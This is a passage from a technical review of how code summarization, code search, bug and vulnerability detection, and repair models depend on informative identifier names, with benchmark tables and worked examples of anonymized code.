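| DeepSeek V3 | 56.2 / 51.9 | 87.7 / 76.7 | 83.6 / 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 56.0 / 48.1 | 86.2 / 66.4 | 77.5 / 78.2 |

The class summaries lost between 11 and 29 points, so the loss in summarization is not just an effect of counting words. But the scores after renaming are averages over the renaming schemes, and the study has no separate summarization score for placeholders. Misleading names did more damage than placeholders in Face/Off, so placeholders alone would probably lower the scores less than this. GPT-4o graded all the models' summaries, including its own.

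Le and colleagues report that the models' summaries usually stated what a class was for when the code had its original names, but often described the code line by line after renaming. One of the classes implements Minesweeper and uses names like `MinesweeperGame`, `sweep` and `check_won`. GPT-4o's summary of the original code identified the game and described how a player wins. Its summary of the renamed code described updates to a grid and increments to neighboring cells, without naming the game.

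The renamed code may still show what the class is for, since a person who knows Minesweeper might well recognize a grid in which each cell holds the number of mines next to it. The differences between the models also suggest this. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 had almost the same class score on the original code, but after renaming GPT-4o lost 29 points while DeepSeek V3 still scored 76.7. The renamed classes must therefore contain enough information for a score of 76.7. Information that only the names held can explain at most about 11 of the points GPT-4o lost, and the rest of the loss is due to a weakness of GPT-4o.

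On the contest programs, three of the models lost only 3 to 6 points and Llama 4 Maverick improved slightly. Part of the reason is that these programs have little to lose. The median length of a variable name is about two characters in LiveCodeBench and about eight in ClassEval. The code of a contest solution also tends to show its purpose, as in this example from the study, rewritten here with numbered placeholders:

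```python
def FUNC1(VAR1: str) -> str:
    VAR1 = list(VAR1)
    VAR2 = len(VAR1)
    for VAR3 in range(VAR2):
        VAR4 = min(VAR1[VAR3], VAR1[VAR2 - 1 - VAR3])
        VAR1[VAR3] = VAR4
        VAR1[VAR2 - 1 - VAR3] = VAR4
    return "".join(VAR1)
```

The loop pairs each character with the one at the same distance from the other end and replaces both with whichever comes earlier in the alphabet, which turns the string into a palindrome. The summaries included this whether or not the variables had their original names. This function has no wider purpose that a summary could miss, whereas the tax function could belong to a shop, a tax office or a school exercise.

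The contest results also suggest that unfamiliar text isn't the main explanation. If unfamiliar names alone were the problem, the same renaming schemes should have lowered performance more on the contest code. The comparison is imperfect because a long class contains more names to replace than a short function.

### Models trained without the names

Training the model on code without names tests more directly whether unfamiliar text is the cause. Haldar and Hockenmaier did this with CodeT5. They hid only the function's name, replacing each letter with the next one in the alphabet, so `get_vid_from_url` became `hfu_wje_gspn_vsm`. In other versions, they gave the function another function's name or kept only its first line, which contains its name and parameters. The table shows BLEU-4 scores.

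| Input | CodeT5 | CodeT5, retrained on this input | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.66 | 17.66 | 22.41 |
| Function name hidden | 11.59 | 14.80 | 21.25 |
| Another function's name | 11.34 | 13.12 | 21.23 |
| First line only | 13.94 | 15.27 | 18.16 |

Retraining recovered 3.2 of the 6.1 points CodeT5 lost when the function name was hidden, so unfamiliar text explains about half of that loss. Face/Off's placeholders also replace the other local names, and fine-tuning on anonymized code recovered about 42% of the loss they caused in CodeT5. Retraining helped less when functions had the wrong names.

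CodeT5 scored higher when given only a function's first line, which contains its name and parameters, than when given the whole function without its name, even after retraining. Llama 2 did better with the body, and hiding the function's name by shifting its letters lowered its score by only about one point. That small drop may understate how much Llama 2 relies on names, because the variables kept theirs and a capable model might decode the shifted letters.

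Separating lost intent from changed wording requires retraining a model without names and scoring its summaries by meaning. Haldar and Hockenmaier came close by also using BERTScore, which compares words through a neural network's vectors and so gives credit for synonyms. CodeT5 scored 83.95 with the original names, 78.57 with the function's name hidden and 81.25 after retraining. Unrelated descriptions typically score about 75, so the 2.7 points still missing after retraining are close to a third of the original score's lead over them. This suggests that the summaries lost content, but BERTScore closely tracked BLEU in the study and may share some of its bias.

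An older experiment, in *A Neural Model for Generating Natural Language Summaries of Program Subroutines* (LeClair, Jiang and McMillan, 2019), removed far more than the function's name. It used about 2.1 million Java methods, and no project had methods in both the training and the test data. One version of the network received both the words in the code and its syntax tree. Another received only the tree, in which `OTHER` replaced every name except those of Java's own classes. The BLEU score was 19.6 with the words and 9.5 without them. The researchers trained the second version on such trees from the start, so unfamiliar text can't explain the difference.

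The network without words could still sometimes infer a method's action from the structure of the code. For a short method that stores a value in the field `tokenUrl`, the reference summary was "sets the token url", and the network with words produced exactly that. The network without words also output that the method sets the value of a property, but with a symbol for an unknown word in place of the property's name. Over the whole test, it got the first word of the summary, usually a verb, right 33% of the time, compared with 52% for the network with words.

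Occasionally the structure was enough. One method closes a network connection inside a block that catches errors, then sets a variable to `false`. From the tree alone, the network generated "closes the connection", which is closer to the reference than its summary with the words available. The training data contained methods of the same shape that also stop or close something. A network with numbered placeholders would probably score higher than 9.5, because `OTHER`, like `UNK`, hides which occurrences refer to the same variable and also erases external method names such as `close`.

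### Programs that arrive without names

People who analyze compiled software usually have to work without the original names. A compiled program, or binary, can include a table of its function names, but commercial software makers and malware writers often remove it to save space and hinder analysis. A decompiler such as Ghidra has to generate names such as `param_1` for the code it recovers.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues fine-tuned CodeT5 separately on several versions of the same C functions. The right-hand column gives BLEU-4 after they removed near-duplicate functions from the data and retrained.

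| Input | All functions | Without near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| C source | 60.83 | 45.86 |
| Decompiled, with function names | 58.82 | 42.48 |
| Decompiled, own function name removed | 46.99 | not tested |
| Decompiled, all identifiers replaced | 44.21 | 25.38 |
| Decompiled from a stripped binary | 11.26 | 7.19 |

Compiling and decompiling removes almost all variable names and comments, yet the score fell by only 2 points. Removing the function's name lowered it by another 12 points, and replacing all the other identifiers lowered it by less than 3 more. This agrees with the results of Face/Off, where the function's name also mattered most.

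The near-duplicates make the loss from using placeholders look smaller than it is. Replacing all identifiers lowered the score by 25% on the full data and by 40% on the data without near-duplicates, perhaps because a model can match a function to one in its training data and repeat that function's comment. Names seem to help with this matching too. Al-Kaswan and colleagues examined 25 high-scoring summaries and found that each had a counterpart in the training data with a similar summary. The matching functions tended to have similar names, even though their code was quite different.

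The drop to 11.26 for stripped binaries comes mostly from faulty decompilation, not from the loss of names. Without the symbol table, Ghidra often can't identify where a function begins and ends, and many of the functions it produced broke off after a few instructions. The version with all identifiers replaced gives a better estimate of the effect of losing names, because Ghidra still had the symbol table while decompiling.

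If a function's code determined its name, a good model could restore the name after it was removed, and no information would be lost. *REBENCH* (2026) tests how well language models recover names from stripped binaries. On machine code for common desktop processors, the best models reached F1 scores of only 0.05 to 0.10 for function names, on a scale from 0 to 1. On software from real devices, all the models scored close to zero. The models did better on variable names, which may follow common conventions more closely. Part of the difficulty is reading machine code, so the low scores don't prove that the code lacks the information needed to recover function names.

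*BinXSight* (2026) describes a system that summarizes a whole stripped program instead of one function. The system divides the program into modules, uses a language model to infer what each one does, and combines the results. Its developers tested it in a user study and on real malware, and consider it practical. A function with no name may be easier to interpret alongside the functions that call it, and single-function tests like those above leave out that context.

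## How much does code search depend on informative names?

A code search tool takes a programmer's description, such as "compute the total price including tax", and ranks the functions in a collection by how well they match it. The description is written in ordinary words, and most of the ordinary words in a function are in its names, so replacing `total_price` with `VAR1` leaves much less to compare with the description. In published tests, replacing names with placeholders lowers search scores by 2 to more than 50 points, depending largely on how much of the description still matches the rest of the code.

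### How a search tool ranks functions

Older tools count the words that a query and a function have in common. Most current ones use embeddings. A neural network turns each text into a vector, so that texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The tool computes a vector for every function in advance and stores it in an index. For a new query q it computes one more vector, h_q, and ranks each function c by the cosine similarity

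sim(q, c) = h_q · h_c / (|h_q| |h_c|)

which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

The network learns from pairs of functions and descriptions, often the functions' own comments. With N pairs in a training batch, a common loss for pair i is

Lᵢ = −log [ exp(sim(qᵢ, cᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(qᵢ, cⱼ)/τ) ]

where j runs over all N functions and τ is a small constant. The loss falls as the description becomes more similar to its own function than to the others. Comments often repeat words from the names in the code, and Gupta, Lakshmy and Xie (2025), in *SACL*, suggest that search models rely on names because they learn this overlap.

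The usual score for code search is the mean reciprocal rank, or MRR. If the right function comes first for one query, second for another and tenth for a third, the reciprocal ranks are 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and their mean is 0.53, or 53%. Recall@1, the share of queries for which the right function comes first, is 33%. *Approaching Code Search for Python as a Translation Retrieval Problem* (2024) interprets an MRR of 0.9186 as finding the right function first 91.86% of the time, but the true share could be as low as 84% if the right function came second for every other query. The same study found that MRR drops as the number of candidates grows, so scores from collections of different sizes are not comparable.

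### What is left for the query to match

Gupta and colleagues removed comments, docstrings and informative names from Python functions in stages and measured how often GIST-large, a general embedding model, ranked the right function first (Recall@1). On MBPP, a collection of short programming tasks, it did so for 98.6% of queries when the code was unchanged. Removing comments and docstrings reduced this to 62.4%. Replacing function names as well reduced it to 22.0%, and also replacing variable names reduced it to 9.0%.

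On HumanEval, another set of short Python problems, they also reported the average rank of the right function, with docstrings removed throughout. It was 1.35 when placeholders replaced variable names, 8.05 when they replaced function names, and 87.18 when they replaced both. Either kind of name can evidently make up for much of the loss of the other. Names are unusually helpful here because the queries include the function's first line exactly as it appears in the code.

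Earlier results also suggest that code search depends on informative names. *CCT-Code* (2023) reports that replacing function and variable names with placeholders in AdvTest, a Python test set, lowered CodeBERT's MRR from 86.9% to 50.7%. *A Comparison of Code Embeddings and Beyond* (2021) found that models that read code as plain text generally did better at search than models built on the syntax tree, although code2seq beat them all. Some test designers now hide names. *Scientific Code Search at Scale* (2026), for example, masks identifiers because a system could otherwise score well by matching keywords.

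### CLARC: code with and without helper functions

The most detailed measurements come from Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *CLARC*, a benchmark of C and C++ functions from popular GitHub projects. It has 1,245 pairs of queries and functions for testing, from 45 projects, and 5,472 for training, from 99 others. Every function compiles, and the test functions fall into three groups:

- Group 1 (526 functions) uses only the standard library.
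- Group 2 (469 functions) also uses types that the programmers defined.
- Group 3 (250 functions) calls helper functions that the programmers wrote. One version of this group stores each helper as a separate search result, and the other merges the helpers with the main function into one text.

Language models wrote the queries, with instructions to describe what a function does without using function or variable names. In a blind comparison on 125 functions per group, three doctoral students rated these descriptions at least as highly as ones written by experienced engineers.

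The "neutralized" setting replaces names with placeholders that show their role, such as `func_a`, `var_b` and `class_d`. The "randomized" setting uses random strings, with scores averaged over ten draws. Each cell below gives three MRR scores in percent, for original names, placeholders and random names.

| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3, separate | Group 3, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 58.8 / 40.2 / 29.5 | 46.7 / 15.7 / 11.3 | 47.8 / 5.4 / 5.6 | 17.8 / 5.2 / 5.2 |
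| Nomic-emb-code | 86.2 / 84.0 / 72.8 | 91.6 / 67.7 / 48.2 | 80.6 / 27.2 / 21.2 | 64.9 / 34.2 / 26.1 |
| OASIS | 86.5 / 83.7 / 78.7 | 88.3 / 68.9 / 60.2 | 73.7 / 29.1 / 29.1 | 63.5 / 36.1 / 30.5 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-large | 80.2 / 70.1 / 60.8 | 81.7 / 37.1 / 27.6 | 74.5 / 21.4 / 18.4 | 78.8 / 29.4 / 28.6 |
| Voyage-code-3 | 86.9 / 84.2 / 80.7 | 92.1 / 77.2 / 69.4 | 80.5 / 31.4 / 35.3 | 85.4 / 58.6 / 61.2 |

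In Group 1, placeholders cost the three strongest models less than 3 points. One of the functions in this group, originally called `IsDigit`, would look like this:

```c
static bool func_a(const char var_a) {
    return ('0' <= var_a) && (var_a <= '9');
}
```

Its query describes a function that takes a `char`, checks whether it lies between '0' and '9', and returns a `bool`, all of which is still in the code. CLARC's queries average about 85 tokens and describe inputs, outputs and behavior, so they are easier to match to code without names than a short query about purpose would be. A search for "price including tax" would have little to match in the anonymized tax function.

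The losses in Group 2 range from 15 to 45 points. Wang, Huang and colleagues conclude that the models depend on descriptive type names. The queries probably contribute to the losses too, because the instructions for this group called for the declared input and output types. One query mentions the type `OptAnc` and its fields `left` and `right`, none of which would appear in the anonymized code.

In Group 3, helpers are stored separately from the main function, so a model that sees only the main function cannot work out what a call to `func_b` does. Voyage-code-3 dropped by 49 points in this version, compared with 27 when the text included the helpers. The comparison is imperfect because separate helpers also add candidates to the search, but a tool that indexes anonymized functions should probably store helpers with their callers.

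Random names lowered every model's score in Groups 1 and 2 by 4 to 19 points more than placeholders did. The researchers attribute the difference to placeholders such as `func_a` and `var_b` still showing which names are functions and which are variables. Unfamiliar strings may also disturb the models in other ways. However, Voyage-code-3 did slightly better with random names than with placeholders in both versions of Group 3. Placeholders are still the better defense against renaming, because random names give the same function a new vector each time.

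### Misleading names and data flow

Shen and colleagues tested code search on the same 600 functions they used for summarization. They fine-tuned CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT on code with its original names and used OpenAI's Text-embedding-3 without fine-tuning. The scores are MRR in percent.

| Model | Original | Similar | Placeholders | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 93.05 | 84.19 | 72.77 | 37.06 |
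| GraphCodeBERT | 93.98 | 86.78 | 79.81 | 45.82 |
| Text-embedding-3 | 91.48 | 78.13 | 72.15 | 47.21 |

Misleading names hurt search two to three times as much as placeholders did. The misleading names came from randomly chosen functions, so an attacker who searched for harmful names could presumably do more damage. If the index contained only canonical forms, CodeBERT's score would stay at 72.77% under every consistent renaming of the functions. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which random and misleading names both harmed code search, and misleading names were often worse.

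GraphCodeBERT lost 14 points when placeholders replaced the names, while CodeBERT lost 20. The two share an architecture, but GraphCodeBERT also receives the program's data flow, which links each variable to the places its value comes from. Renaming a variable doesn't change these links, so the data flow could well explain the smaller loss. *Bridging Code Graphs and Large Language Models for Better Code Understanding* (2025) offers some support from summarization. Random names lowered the score of a text-only model with 7 billion parameters by 15.2%, but lowered the score of a version with a code graph by only 0.3%.

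There are also reasons to doubt the explanation. *Deep Code Search with Naming-Agnostic Contrastive Multi-View Learning* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes two additional pre-training tasks for GraphCodeBERT, predicting links in the data flow and matching variables in the code to their place in it. The benefit could come from that training rather than from the data-flow input. GraphCodeBERT was also no more robust elsewhere. When placeholders replaced the names, it lost 35% of its summarization score in Face/Off, against 29% for CodeBERT, and the renaming attacks of Wen and colleagues overturned more of its predictions on average. Comparing two copies of the model that differ only in the data-flow input would settle the question, but Face/Off doesn't make this comparison.

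### Search models trained without names

Most of the scores so far come from models that learned from descriptive names, so they overstate the unavoidable loss from removing names. CLARC tests this directly by fine-tuning CodeT5+ on the training pairs, once with the original names and once with placeholders. The table gives MRR in percent, with the merged version of Group 3.

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
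|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | Original names | 76.51 | 67.00 | 41.91 |
| Original names | Placeholders | 70.19 | 31.93 | 14.97 |
| Placeholders | Placeholders | 72.69 | 38.66 | 20.44 |

Training on placeholders recovered about 40% of the loss in Group 1 and about 20% in the other two. The remaining gaps, 4 points in Group 1 and more than 20 in Groups 2 and 3, are better estimates of how much names contribute, at least for this small model and a few thousand examples. Fine-tuning made a larger difference than the choice of names, even when the training code kept its original names. It raised CodeT5+'s score on anonymized Group 1 code from 40.18% to 70.19%. Much of the original weakness was therefore due to C and C++ rather than missing names.

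OASIS responded differently to fine-tuning on placeholders. Its score on anonymized code barely changed in Groups 1 and 3, and fell from 68.91% to 53.25% in Group 2. Fine-tuning on the original names also hurt it in Group 2, so the training itself seems to have damaged a model that was already good. OASIS is therefore a poor guide to what extensive training without names could achieve.

Feng and colleagues built a search model, NACS, that removes variable names from the syntax tree and learns to give similar vectors to altered versions of the same program. Removing the names also removes the links between uses of the same variable, so a second component processes paths through the tree to compensate. They report that NACS beat existing search methods and that different naming styles did not affect its performance.

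*Cross-modal Retrieval Models for Stripped Binary Analysis* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2025) introduces BinSeek, a search model for compiled software that learns to match descriptions to functions from stripped binaries. *Identifier-Free Code Embedding Models for Scalable Search* (2026) includes BinSeek in its comparisons. Results on binaries are weak evidence of how much accuracy is lost by anonymizing source code, because compiling changes much more than the names. In CLARC's Group 1, Voyage-code-3 scored 84.2% on source code with placeholders but 29.0% on compiled assembly code, which had about six times as many lines.

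Another remedy is to add descriptions of the code in plain words. After the first search, Gupta and colleagues had a small language model describe each of the top results. They then combined the query's similarity to the description, weighted 0.7, with its similarity to the code, weighted 0.3. In one example, the query was for a string of numbers separated by spaces. With its names replaced by placeholders, the right function had a similarity of 0.486 to the query, below the 0.540 of an unrelated function that checks for linear sequences. The right function's description, which mentions "space-separated integers", scored 0.726, and the unrelated function's scored 0.559. The combined scores were 0.654 and 0.554, which moved the right function from 18th place to first. Over all of MBPP, with every name replaced, descriptions raised Recall@1 from 9.0% to 18.4%.

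A description written from the canonical form preserves the guarantee if the tool stores one description per canonical form and reuses it. The example above does not qualify yet because the tool left the loop variable `x` unchanged, so renaming it could still change both the vector and the description.

### Indexing both versions

A search tool could store two vectors for each function, one with names and one without, and use whichever is more similar to the query. Suppose the right function scores 0.80 with names and 0.55 without, while an irrelevant one scores 0.40 and 0.45. The right function ranks first, and no renaming can push its score below 0.55. But an attacker can rename identifiers in the irrelevant function using words from the query, which could raise its score with names to 0.85 and rank it first. Averaging the two scores has the same weakness. Because a function's rank also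 depends on its competitors' scores, renaming is guaranteed not to change the ranking only if the tool scores every function without names.

Gupta and colleagues' results also show why a tool shouldn't mix vectors of original and renamed code in one ranking. When they replaced the names in the right function but not in the others, its average rank on HumanEval fell from 87 to 288 with GIST-large and from 26 to 97 with an OpenAI model. The models ranked code with descriptive names higher even when it was irrelevant.

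A compromise is to choose a shortlist by name-free scores, then use names only to rank it. Renaming can then reorder the shortlist but can't remove a function from it. The names would also help to separate functions such as `getWidth` and `getHeight`, which name-free search can't tell apart because their canonical forms are identical. If more of these functions tie than the shortlist can hold, the tool has to choose among them by a rule that ignores names.

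How well this would work depends on how often the shortlist includes the right function. With placeholders, Voyage-code-3 ranked it in the top five for 95% of CLARC's queries in Group 1, 88% in Group 2 and 73% in the merged version of Group 3. With the original names, the figures were 94%, nearly 100% and 99%. For self-contained functions, a shortlist of five made without names would include the right answer about as often as one made with them. For functions with helpers, it would miss the right answer in about a quarter of searches, before the names could help.

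## How much do bug detection, vulnerability detection and program repair depend on informative names?

A bug is a mismatch between what a program does and what its programmer wanted. Identifier names don't affect what the program does, but they are often the only record of what the programmer wanted. How much a bug detector loses without names therefore depends on the kind of bug, since some bugs can't be detected without them and others are just as visible when placeholders replace them.

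### Two kinds of bugs

In JavaScript, the built-in function `setTimeout` runs another function after a delay. It expects that function as the first argument and the delay as the second. Pradel and Sen (2018), in *DeepBugs*, give an example from the web framework Angular.js in which the programmer got the order wrong:

```javascript
function(delay, fn) { setTimeout(delay, fn); }
```

The names make the mistake obvious, because `fn` is short for "function". With placeholders, the code becomes

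```javascript
function(VAR1, VAR2) { setTimeout(VAR1, VAR2); }
```

With its names removed, the correct function `function(fn, delay) { setTimeout(fn, delay); }` becomes the same text as the buggy version. As with the `getHeight` method that returns the width, a name-free detector has to flag both versions or neither. Only the code that calls this function could show which argument is the delay.

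A missing length check is different. This C function copies a text into an array with room for 16 characters:

```c
void save_name(char *input) {
    char buffer[16];
    strcpy(buffer, input);
}
```

The library function `strcpy` copies the whole text without checking whether it fits, so a long input overwrites whatever comes after the array in memory. With placeholders, the function becomes

```c
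void FUN1(char *VAR1) {
    char VAR2[16];
    strcpy(VAR2, VAR1);
}
```

Replacing the names with placeholders doesn't change the array's size or the library call, and there is still no check before the call. A detector that has learned to read placeholders can find this bug as easily as before.

### Finding bugs from names

DeepBugs consists of three detectors that rely almost entirely on names. The detector for swapped arguments takes each JavaScript call with at least two arguments and records the names of the function and the first two arguments, along with a few details such as the function's parameter names. Pradel and Sen assumed that most existing calls are correct and created faulty examples by swapping the arguments. A small neural network then learned to distinguish the two groups without seeing the rest of the program. The other two detectors look for wrong operators, such as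 `<=` instead of `<`, and wrong operands.

The network receives each name as a vector that Word2Vec, a language-processing method, has learned from the surrounding code. Names with similar uses get similar vectors, so a detector trained on `done(error, result)` can flag `done(res, err)` as probably wrong. For comparison, Pradel and Sen also tested the detector with a random vector for each name. The table shows the accuracy in percent on an equal mix of original code and code with inserted bugs.

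| Bug | Learned vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped arguments | 94.70 | 93.88 |
| Wrong operator | 92.21 | 89.15 |
| Wrong operand | 89.06 | 84.79 |

Names may still matter a lot despite the small differences, because each name keeps the same random vector in every file. The network can still learn that `delay` usually comes second in a call to `setTimeout`, and loses only the information that `err` and `error` are related. Numbered placeholders remove far more information, because `VAR1` may be a delay in one file and a function in the next.

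DeepBugs also found bugs that nobody had inserted. Pradel and Sen inspected the 50 highest-ranked warnings from each of the three detectors on 50,000 files. Of the 150 warnings, 95 pointed to bugs, 7 to poor but working code, and 48 were false alarms. The detector for swapped arguments had the highest accuracy on inserted bugs, yet only 23 of its 50 warnings were right. Poorly chosen names were the main cause of false alarms. For example, DeepBugs flagged the correct expression `cs[i].width + each` because `each` is an unusual name for a number that the code adds to a width.

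Some of the bugs that DeepBugs found from names could also be detected without them. In one loop with the counter `i`, the programmer wrote `2%i==0` instead of `i%2==0` to pick out every second step. A model that reads the whole loop can detect that the code divides 2 by a counter, whatever the counter's name. Another bug, `indexOf('-' === 0)`, compares two constants that can never be equal. DeepBugs depends on names partly because its input includes little else, and a current model that reads the surrounding code would have more evidence to use.

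### Variable misuse without names

A variable misuse is a bug in which one valid variable is used where another belongs, as when a programmer copies a line and forgets to change a variable. In the usual test, a network reads a function and points to the wrong variable and to another place where the right variable occurs. If it finds no bug, it points to a "no bug" position instead. The score is the share of faulty functions for which both positions are right.

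Here is the tax function with such a bug, after a tool has replaced the names:

```python
def VAR1(VAR2, VAR3):
    VAR4 = 0
    for VAR5 in VAR2:
        VAR4 = VAR4 + VAR3
    return round(VAR4 * (1 + VAR3), 2)
```

The loop adds `VAR3`, originally `tax_rate`, where it should add `VAR5`, originally `price`. A model can flag this as a possible bug without the original names, because the loop never uses its own variable.

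Chirkova and Troshin (2020), in *Empirical Study of Transformers for Source Code*, trained Transformers on this task with and without names. In Python, the models found and fixed 81.71% of the bugs without names and 81.59% with them. In JavaScript, the figures were 78.47% without names and 75.60% with them. Names seemed to add nothing in Python and to hurt performance in JavaScript.

The likely reason is a limit on vocabulary. The vocabulary of the networks with names covered only the 50,000 most frequent ones. All others were replaced with `UNK`, which affected about a quarter of all values in the code. The networks without names received a numbered placeholder for every variable, so two variables were always distinguishable.

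Chirkova and Troshin separated these two effects in their 2021 paper on rare names. They kept a certain number of frequent names and replaced the others with either numbered placeholders or `UNK`. The table shows the percentage of bugs the network found and fixed.

| Names kept | Python, others numbered | Python, others `UNK` | JavaScript, others numbered | JavaScript, others `UNK` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
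| None | 81.93 | 0.00 | 78.80 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 85.29 | 54.71 | 81.63 | 33.66 |
| 1,000 | 86.76 | 72.36 | 83.05 | 62.87 |
| 10,000 | 87.72 | 79.36 | 82.68 | 73.36 |
| 50,000 | 87.02 | 81.42 | 82.16 | 76.33 |

Keeping frequent names raised the score by up to 5.8 points in Python and 4.3 in JavaScript when the other names were replaced with numbered placeholders. These gains are better estimates of how much names contribute. The Python gain is close to the 5 points that Chirkova's recurrent network with dynamic vectors lost without names.

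A hundred names were enough for more than half of this gain. An attacker may be unable to change many of them, because the experiment treated constants and built-in words such as `None` like variables. If so, a tool that replaces only the programmer's own names would lose less than 5.8 points.

With no limit on the vocabulary, the Python network had a separate vector for each of 622,000 values but scored only 80.16%, less than the network given no names. Most of these names occur so rarely that training hardly changes their initial random vectors, whereas a placeholder such as `VAR1` occurs thousands of times.

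Chirkova and Troshin (2020) also found evidence that names and structure help with different bugs. Averaging the predictions of a network with names and one without raised the Python score to 86.72%, while averaging two networks of the same kind gave less than 83%. The mixed average still depends on names, so it loses the guarantee of robustness to renaming.

How much names matter also depends on what else the network receives. Each element of the input normally includes its role in the syntax, such as whether the program reads or sets a variable. When the researchers left these roles out, the Python score fell to 71.55% with names and to 58.55% without them. Names can evidently make up for part of the missing syntax.

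### How far to trust these scores

The bugs in these tests are artificial. A script replaces a random use of a variable with another variable from the same function, which often produces odd code, such as a loop that ignores its own variable. A programmer is more likely to confuse variables with similar roles, such as `width` and `height`, and then the names may be the only clue. Names could therefore matter more for real bugs than the 4 to 6 points suggest.

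The inserted bugs may also have left unintended traces. In the 2020 study, a network that received only the syntax roles, without names or placeholders, still found and fixed 32% of the Python bugs and 43% of the JavaScript bugs. Replacing one variable with another shouldn't change those roles, so this network should have been unable to tell faulty code from correct code. Such traces would raise every network's score and make names look less necessary than they are.

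Duplicated code can also make anonymization seem to reduce accuracy less than it does, as it did in summarization. Chirkova and Troshin point out that up to 20% of the test examples in common datasets also occur in the training data. They removed duplicates and kept all the code from one GitHub account on the same side of the split. Pradel and Sen used a JavaScript collection whose makers had already removed duplicate files, but Chirkova and Troshin found more to remove from it. Any copies left in the DeepBugs test would help random vectors in particular, since a network that has memorized a call can classify it without information about which names are similar.

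These results are also several years old. The Transformers had about 19 million parameters, not counting the vectors for names, and treated each name as a single unit. Current models split an unknown name into fragments and can still tell it from other names, so they don't have the `UNK` problem that made hidden names look better in 2020. The benefit of keeping informative names is therefore more likely to carry over to current models than the benefit of hiding them.

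### Symbolic names in vulnerability detection

A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can exploit, such as the missing length check before `strcpy`. Some of the first neural detectors for vulnerabilities replaced names as a matter of course. *VulDeePecker* (2018) describes a system for C and C++ that works as follows:

1. Find all calls to library functions, using a list of 6,045 such calls.
2. For each argument of a call, collect the statements that influence it. If the function reads outside input, collect the statements that the argument influences instead.
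3. Combine these statements into one short text, called a code gadget, which can include lines from several functions.
4. Delete the comments, then replace the programmer's variables with `VAR1`, `VAR2` and so on, and the programmer's functions with `FUN1`, `FUN2` and so on.
5. Classify the gadget as vulnerable or safe with a recurrent network.

Step 4 replaces only names that the programmer defined, so library names such as `strcpy` stay. The detector would struggle without them, because it could not tell from a placeholder like `FUN3` that a call copies text without checking its length.

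This procedure comes close to a canonical form, except that when a gadget combines lines from functions that have no natural order, the system orders them randomly. The same program can therefore produce two different texts, as it can with random names.

The experiments in *VulDeePecker* cover different types of vulnerability, experts' choice of library calls, and comparisons with other detection tools, but they do not measure the effect of the symbolic names. *μVulDeePecker* (2020), a later version that also identifies the type of vulnerability, applies the same replacement in training and in use.

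A newer study, *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2025), does compare the same functions with and without informative names. It tested 18 language models, from CodeBERT to GPT-5 Mini. For some of the better models, it replaced all variables, parameters and strings in the test functions with symbols such as `VAR0`, `PARAM0` and `STRING0`.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of vulnerable functions that a model flags and the share of safe functions that it leaves alone. Guessing scores 50%. Replacing the names and strings lowered balanced accuracy by only 1% on average.

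That average combines two larger changes in opposite directions. With symbols in the code, the models raised fewer false alarms but missed more vulnerabilities. If the share of functions a model flags fell by 4 percentage points among vulnerable functions and 2 points among safe ones, its balanced accuracy would fall by only 1 point. But in the study's test set, with 694 vulnerable and 22,450 safe functions, it would miss about 28 more vulnerabilities and raise about 449 fewer false alarms.

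The true loss from hiding names could be higher or lower than 1%. The models had learned from code with its original names, so training on symbols might recover part of the loss. The researchers also replaced strings, which a defense against renaming would leave unchanged. But they did not replace function names, which contributed most to summaries.

The models were also not very accurate to begin with, so they had little to lose. The best of the small models, PDBERT, had a balanced accuracy of 78% on this test set, and fewer than one in ten of its warnings were right. Other changes that don't alter what the code does lowered scores more than replacing the names did. Removing line breaks lowered PDBERT's score by 6.9%, and reversing the conditions of `if` statements lowered the average score by 15.8%. GPT-5 Mini did worse than most of the fine-tuned models on recent vulnerabilities, but the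 study doesn't show how today's strongest models would respond to code without names.

The renaming attacks of Wen and colleagues overturned between 41% and 77% of the correct predictions of three vulnerability detectors. This is compatible with the 1% because the attacks search for the most harmful names for each function, whereas neutral symbols can correct some predictions while spoiling others. Together, the results suggest that names strongly influence these detectors but contain little reliable information about vulnerabilities. If so, removing names would prevent a serious attack with little loss of accuracy.

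### Wrong labels and hidden code

Errors in the data make it hard to be sure that removing names reduces accuracy only slightly. Many datasets label a function as vulnerable if a security patch changed it, even when the change was unrelated to the vulnerability. Li and colleagues therefore used PrimeVul, a dataset whose stricter labeling rules had improved label accuracy by 26% to 67%.

Most of the small models read at most 512 tokens of a function, so even a correct label can be wrong for the part they see. Li and colleagues compared 5,480 vulnerable functions with their repaired versions and found that the visible parts were identical in 1,473 pairs, or 27%. A model must give both functions in such a pair the same answer, so it gets exactly one right, with or without names. A test with many such pairs would make names look less useful than they are.

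To reduce the problem, the researchers shortened the functions, keeping lines related to library calls, arrays, pointers and arithmetic. They took this idea from SySeVR, another vulnerability detector. Training on the shortened functions improved performance by 4% on average.

Random splits, by contrast, may exaggerate the value of names. One patch often fixes the same mistake in several similar functions, and a random split can put some of these in the training data and others in the test data. A model could then recognize a test function by the names it shares with similar functions in the training data. *VulDeePecker* split its programs randomly. Li and colleagues instead sorted the functions of each vulnerability type by date and trained on the older ones, which keeps later fixes out of the training data.

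### Repairing code and restoring its names

A repair model has to produce code that a programmer can use, so a tool that hides the names must also put them back. For the faulty tax function, this takes four steps:

1. Replace the names and save the list of replacements, in which `VAR4` is `total` and `VAR5` is `price`.
2. Give the model the function with placeholders.
3. Receive the corrected line, `VAR4 = VAR4 + VAR5`.
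4. Look up each placeholder in the list, which gives `total = total + price`.

Renaming the variables first changes only the list, so the repair stays the same up to the names.

Placeholders also give a model fewer names to choose from when it writes code. The Python functions in the variable-misuse data contain 622,000 different values, but no function has more than 250 syntax elements, so 250 placeholders are enough for any of them. In a related test on code completion, the network without names trained twice as fast because it had fewer possible outputs to score. Chirkova and Troshin mention that DeepFix, an early system for repairing common errors in C programs, also replaced all identifiers.

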